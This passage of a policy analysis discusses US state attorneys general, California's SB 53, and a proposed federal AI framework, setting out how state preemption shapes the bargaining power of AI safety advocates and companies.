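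State officials have defended their own laws while also pressing for federal rules. Thirty-six attorneys general opposed adding preemption to the 2025 defence bill, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. In September 2026, Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general asked Congress to regulate large AI models immediately, according to the department's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The two positions are consistent because the officials objected to losing state laws without a replacement.

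SB 53 itself gives safety advocates little to trade, because a company that already publishes its framework and has little to report gains almost nothing by escaping the law. Companies have more reason to fear what states might do next, especially since Newsom raised the idea of a kill switch and left open a special legislative session on AI, as CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reported. Safety advocates' main bargaining power is therefore the states' freedom to pass stronger laws. Trahan's November outline would preserve that freedom and add federal rules, which would be a better deal for safety advocates than any they could have had in 2025. For the same reason, companies are unlikely to accept it easily.
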